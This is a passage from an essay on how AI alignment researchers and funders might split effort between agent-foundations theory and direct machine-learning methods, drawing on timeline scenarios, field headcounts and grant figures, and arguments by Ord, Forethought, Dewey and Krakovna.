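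Toby Ord considered the timing of work more generally in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help, so early researchers may study the wrong danger or solve a problem that later tools would have made easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

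He also gave four reasons to start some work early:

- Changing direction helps more if it happens sooner.
- People benefit for longer from skills they learn early.
- Early recruits can bring in others, so a field can grow exponentially for a while.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, and adding more people later can't make up for a late start.

The usual argument for starting on foundations now is that some steps of the research have to be done in sequence. Ord was less sure of this argument than of his other points, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. Research on a theory of agents could easily take longer than a business project, but anyone who relies on this argument should be able to say which steps depend on which earlier ones.

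When Ord wrote, surveys of AI experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing directions, building skills and recruiting people, and leaving most of the specific research until later. That decade is over, and researchers can now study systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. The difficulty of foreseeing which research will be useful is therefore a much weaker reason to delay work on machine-learning alignment techniques. Theorists can still spend years on the wrong definition, even if their results would hold for any AI design.

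*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, challenges the view that short timelines always deserve the most attention. It compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as the expected effect of someone's work in a given scenario, leaving aside how likely the scenario is. Short timelines are neglected and probably riskier, which increases leverage. Longer timelines give people time to recruit, learn and start large projects, and the world may be better able to use a good outcome.

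Forethought's two estimates imply that preventing an AI takeover is worth roughly 30% or 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition is more likely to leave a handful of people in control of everything. A person would therefore have to reduce the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as reducing it by 1 point in the 2035 scenario. Preventing a takeover is worth no more in the 2045 scenario than in the 2027 one under the same estimates, largely because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then.

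These figures are very rough, and Forethought accepts that its ranking might have been different on another day. The figures also make little difference to the example. If "long" means 2035, multiplying both long-timeline values by 1.3 to 1.5 raises the share for foundations from 9.5% to 11% or 12%. If it means 2045, the share falls to between 7% and 9%.

Researchers and funders shouldn't all weight short and long timelines the same way. Forethought thinks experienced people who can start immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines, because there will be too few of them if powerful AI comes soon. Funders should focus more on timelines closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two and because they may later be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour. Forethought adds that putting off all slow work has drawbacks, even if that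 work would help only in the later scenarios.

Forethought's reasoning suggests that an experienced experimenter should usually keep doing experiments, while a funder with money to spend over ten years has more reason to support theorists. However, Forethought was not comparing agent foundations with direct methods.

### Where the people and money are

The September 2025 count of 620 technical staff included only three active organisations that worked mainly on agent foundations. Together they had eight people, or 1.3% of the total. The count listed MIRI's ten-person research team as having closed in 2024.

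Eight is too low for the whole field because the list leaves out several independent theorists. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, groups work by subject instead of by employer. It lists ten papers and posts on agent foundations, ten on natural abstraction, six from Vanessa Kosoy's programme and four on agents that have to trust their successors. That is thirty in a year, compared with 44 for sparse coding alone, a method of finding concepts inside a network. Estimates compiled alongside the survey are three people for Kosoy's programme and between one and ten each for natural abstraction and trust between agents. About twenty theorists in total seems a reasonable guess, though it could be wrong by a factor of two.

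The total for direct methods is just as uncertain. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on adjusting models' outputs through training, mostly in the teams that prepare models for release. The staff count included only 85 safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Replacing the 85 with 500 would bring the field to about 1,000 people. But much of those teams' work makes a product more useful or polite, and it is debatable how much of that work will help align a more powerful system.

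Neither source is precise. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and mostly found work that was ready to publish, so it probably missed some early theory. A reader also found that it had listed three outputs from one company under titles that don't exist. The staff count missed many university and Chinese researchers, according to an academic who said his own centre had about 18 technical people, not the ten listed.

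| | Field of 620 | Field of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share for foundations if they have 20 people | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| People needed at 3.3% (10% chance of long timelines) | 20 | 33 |
| People needed at 9.5% (40% chance of long timelines) | 59 | 95 |

If the chance of long timelines is 10%, the example suggests that the field has about the right number of theorists or slightly too few. If the chance is 40%, the field should have three to five times as many. The example's values are invented, so it is not evidence that foundations are underfunded, but it shows what someone would have to believe to think they are.

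Figures for money are harder to divide between the two. The British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round received more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 funded. The fund reached £27 million, an average of about £450,000 a project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the total.

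The winners include mathematicians and learning theorists, but UK AISI doesn't separate theory from direct methods, and many projects would be hard to classify. Economists at Yale and MIT are using the mathematics of incentives to study how to control advanced AI. Researchers at Stanford are developing a training procedure whose results follow a known probability distribution, so that developers can better predict what kind of network they will get. Both projects are more theoretical than most direct work, but neither is an attempt to give a general account of what an agent is.

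UK AISI had planned to take new applications in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Agent foundations is cheap by comparison. If each theorist costs £150,000 a year, twenty cost £3 million a year and sixty cost £9 million. A few large funders could easily afford that, so finding forty more people who would do the work well is probably harder than funding them.

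### What funders should support

Daniel Dewey doubted in 2017 that MIRI's programme would help much, but he still wanted his employer to fund some of it. He thought that if the work did turn out to matter, few other funders or AI researchers were likely to support it. MIRI could also expand with money alone, whereas other safety projects usually needed a lot of staff time as well. But he expected most of the benefit of his employer's grants to come from bringing more machine-learning experts into alignment, and MIRI's research had attracted few of them.

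He concluded that the programme should be large enough to keep producing evidence about whether the theory applies to advanced AI and to give other researchers a chance to encounter it and be persuaded. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

Early work on foundations might be worth funding for the evidence it could provide. Suppose there is a 10% chance that foundations deserve the same weight as direct methods, 2.2, and a 90% chance that they are worthless. Their average weight is then 0.22, which gives them a share of about 9%. But the right share is half in the first case and nothing in the second. If early work could show which case is real, the field could later adjust the share to match.

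That argument is weaker for research that could run for decades without an answer. Nine years after Dewey wrote, people still disagree about whether a theory of agents would apply to trained networks. He said that attempts to explain or repair existing AI systems with such theories would be very informative and were the most likely thing to make him more optimistic. A funder who follows his advice should therefore pay for some of those attempts and agree beforehand on what would count as failure. The group whose size he approved of has since moved to policy, so there may be too few theorists left to provide the evidence he wanted.

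Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made a different argument the same year, comparing the field to an investment portfolio in which a line of research is worth having if it covers reasonable assumptions that nobody else is exploring. She considered MIRI's work quite useful, though controversial, because it depended on an unusual combination of assumptions.

The formula scores each programme separately, so the expected weights miss her point that a theory is worth most if direct methods fail, since developers would then have little else to use. For the same reason, ten more projects that all rely on readable chains of thought would add less protection than their individual scores suggest. However, an assumption isn't worth funding just because it is unusual, and the portfolio argument doesn't determine how much money each one should get.

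How a charity should divide its money depends on what others fund. AI companies have commercial reasons to fund direct methods and will probably keep doing so whatever charities do. Suppose 500 of the field's 1,000 people work on direct methods at companies, and charities and governments support the other 500. To have 33 people working on agent foundations, charities and governments would need to put 6.6% of their 500 there, although 33 is only 3.3% of the whole field. To have 95, they would need 19%. A charity trying to balance the whole field should therefore give agent foundations about twice the share that the formula recommends.

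The sceptical reader who debated the PIBBSS funder had a more basic objection, that companies might not use a better theory even if they had one. The reader expected them to go ahead with methods that are many times easier and depend on AI improving slowly. Those methods will probably be good enough if it does improve slowly, but if it doesn't, the companies will find out too late. The reader could imagine companies choosing differently if researchers found convincing early signs of a dangerous acceleration, or if theorists invented a method so good that companies would prefer it even when progress was slow. Both seemed unlikely, though the reader didn't think this made the research worthless.

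This would greatly reduce the value of foundations. If companies had only a one in five chance of using the results, the weight of 0.23 would fall to 0.046 and the share from 9.5% to 2%. The objection is strongest against theories that require developers to build a different kind of AI, since a company in a race has strong reasons to refuse. It is much weaker against a result that improves an interpretability tool or helps people check AI-written research, because developers could use such a result without changing their systems. Governments could also require the better method, and *Plan A* describes a hypothetical agreement strong enough to do that. A funder who doesn't expect such an agreement should prefer theory that people can apply to ordinary trained networks.

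### Personal fit and changing fields

For an individual, talent and experience can easily matter more than the weights. One reader of Ord's essay argued that an excellent AI researcher should probably do AI research even if the field would benefit more from an average recruiter than from an average researcher.

Suppose there are 20 theorists and 600 people working on direct methods. With a 10% chance of long timelines, W/x is almost the same for both, so people should do whichever they are better at. With a 40% chance, an average newcomer adds about three times as much in theory, so someone should choose direct work only if they would be more than three times as productive there. Differences that large are common in research, especially between someone with years of relevant training and someone without it.

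Students should weight timelines differently from experienced researchers. A student who needs five more years of training will contribute little to either programme if powerful AI arrives in two, so the choice should depend mainly on longer timelines. If only the long scenario counts, the values in the example are 1 and 0.5, and foundations should get a third of such students. If students can also do useful work under short timelines, as some people think, foundations should get a smaller share. Students also have to consider whether they can find a good supervisor, which is a problem in a field of about twenty people.

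Moving from theory to experiments is probably easier than moving the other way, because AI can now help a great deal with coding. It is much less help with new concepts, so an experimenter who moves into theory still has to learn most of it slowly. This is a reason to keep good theorists in the field when timelines look short, since replacing them would take years if the forecasts turned out to be wrong. A newcomer who chooses theory also gives up less than it seems, because moving to experiments later is fairly easy.

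A researcher equally suited to both fields can work on a problem that needs both. They could, for example, test whether the concepts that Wentworth and Lorell's theory predicts appear in several trained networks. They would learn the mathematics and the practical skills, and produce the kind of evidence Dewey wanted.
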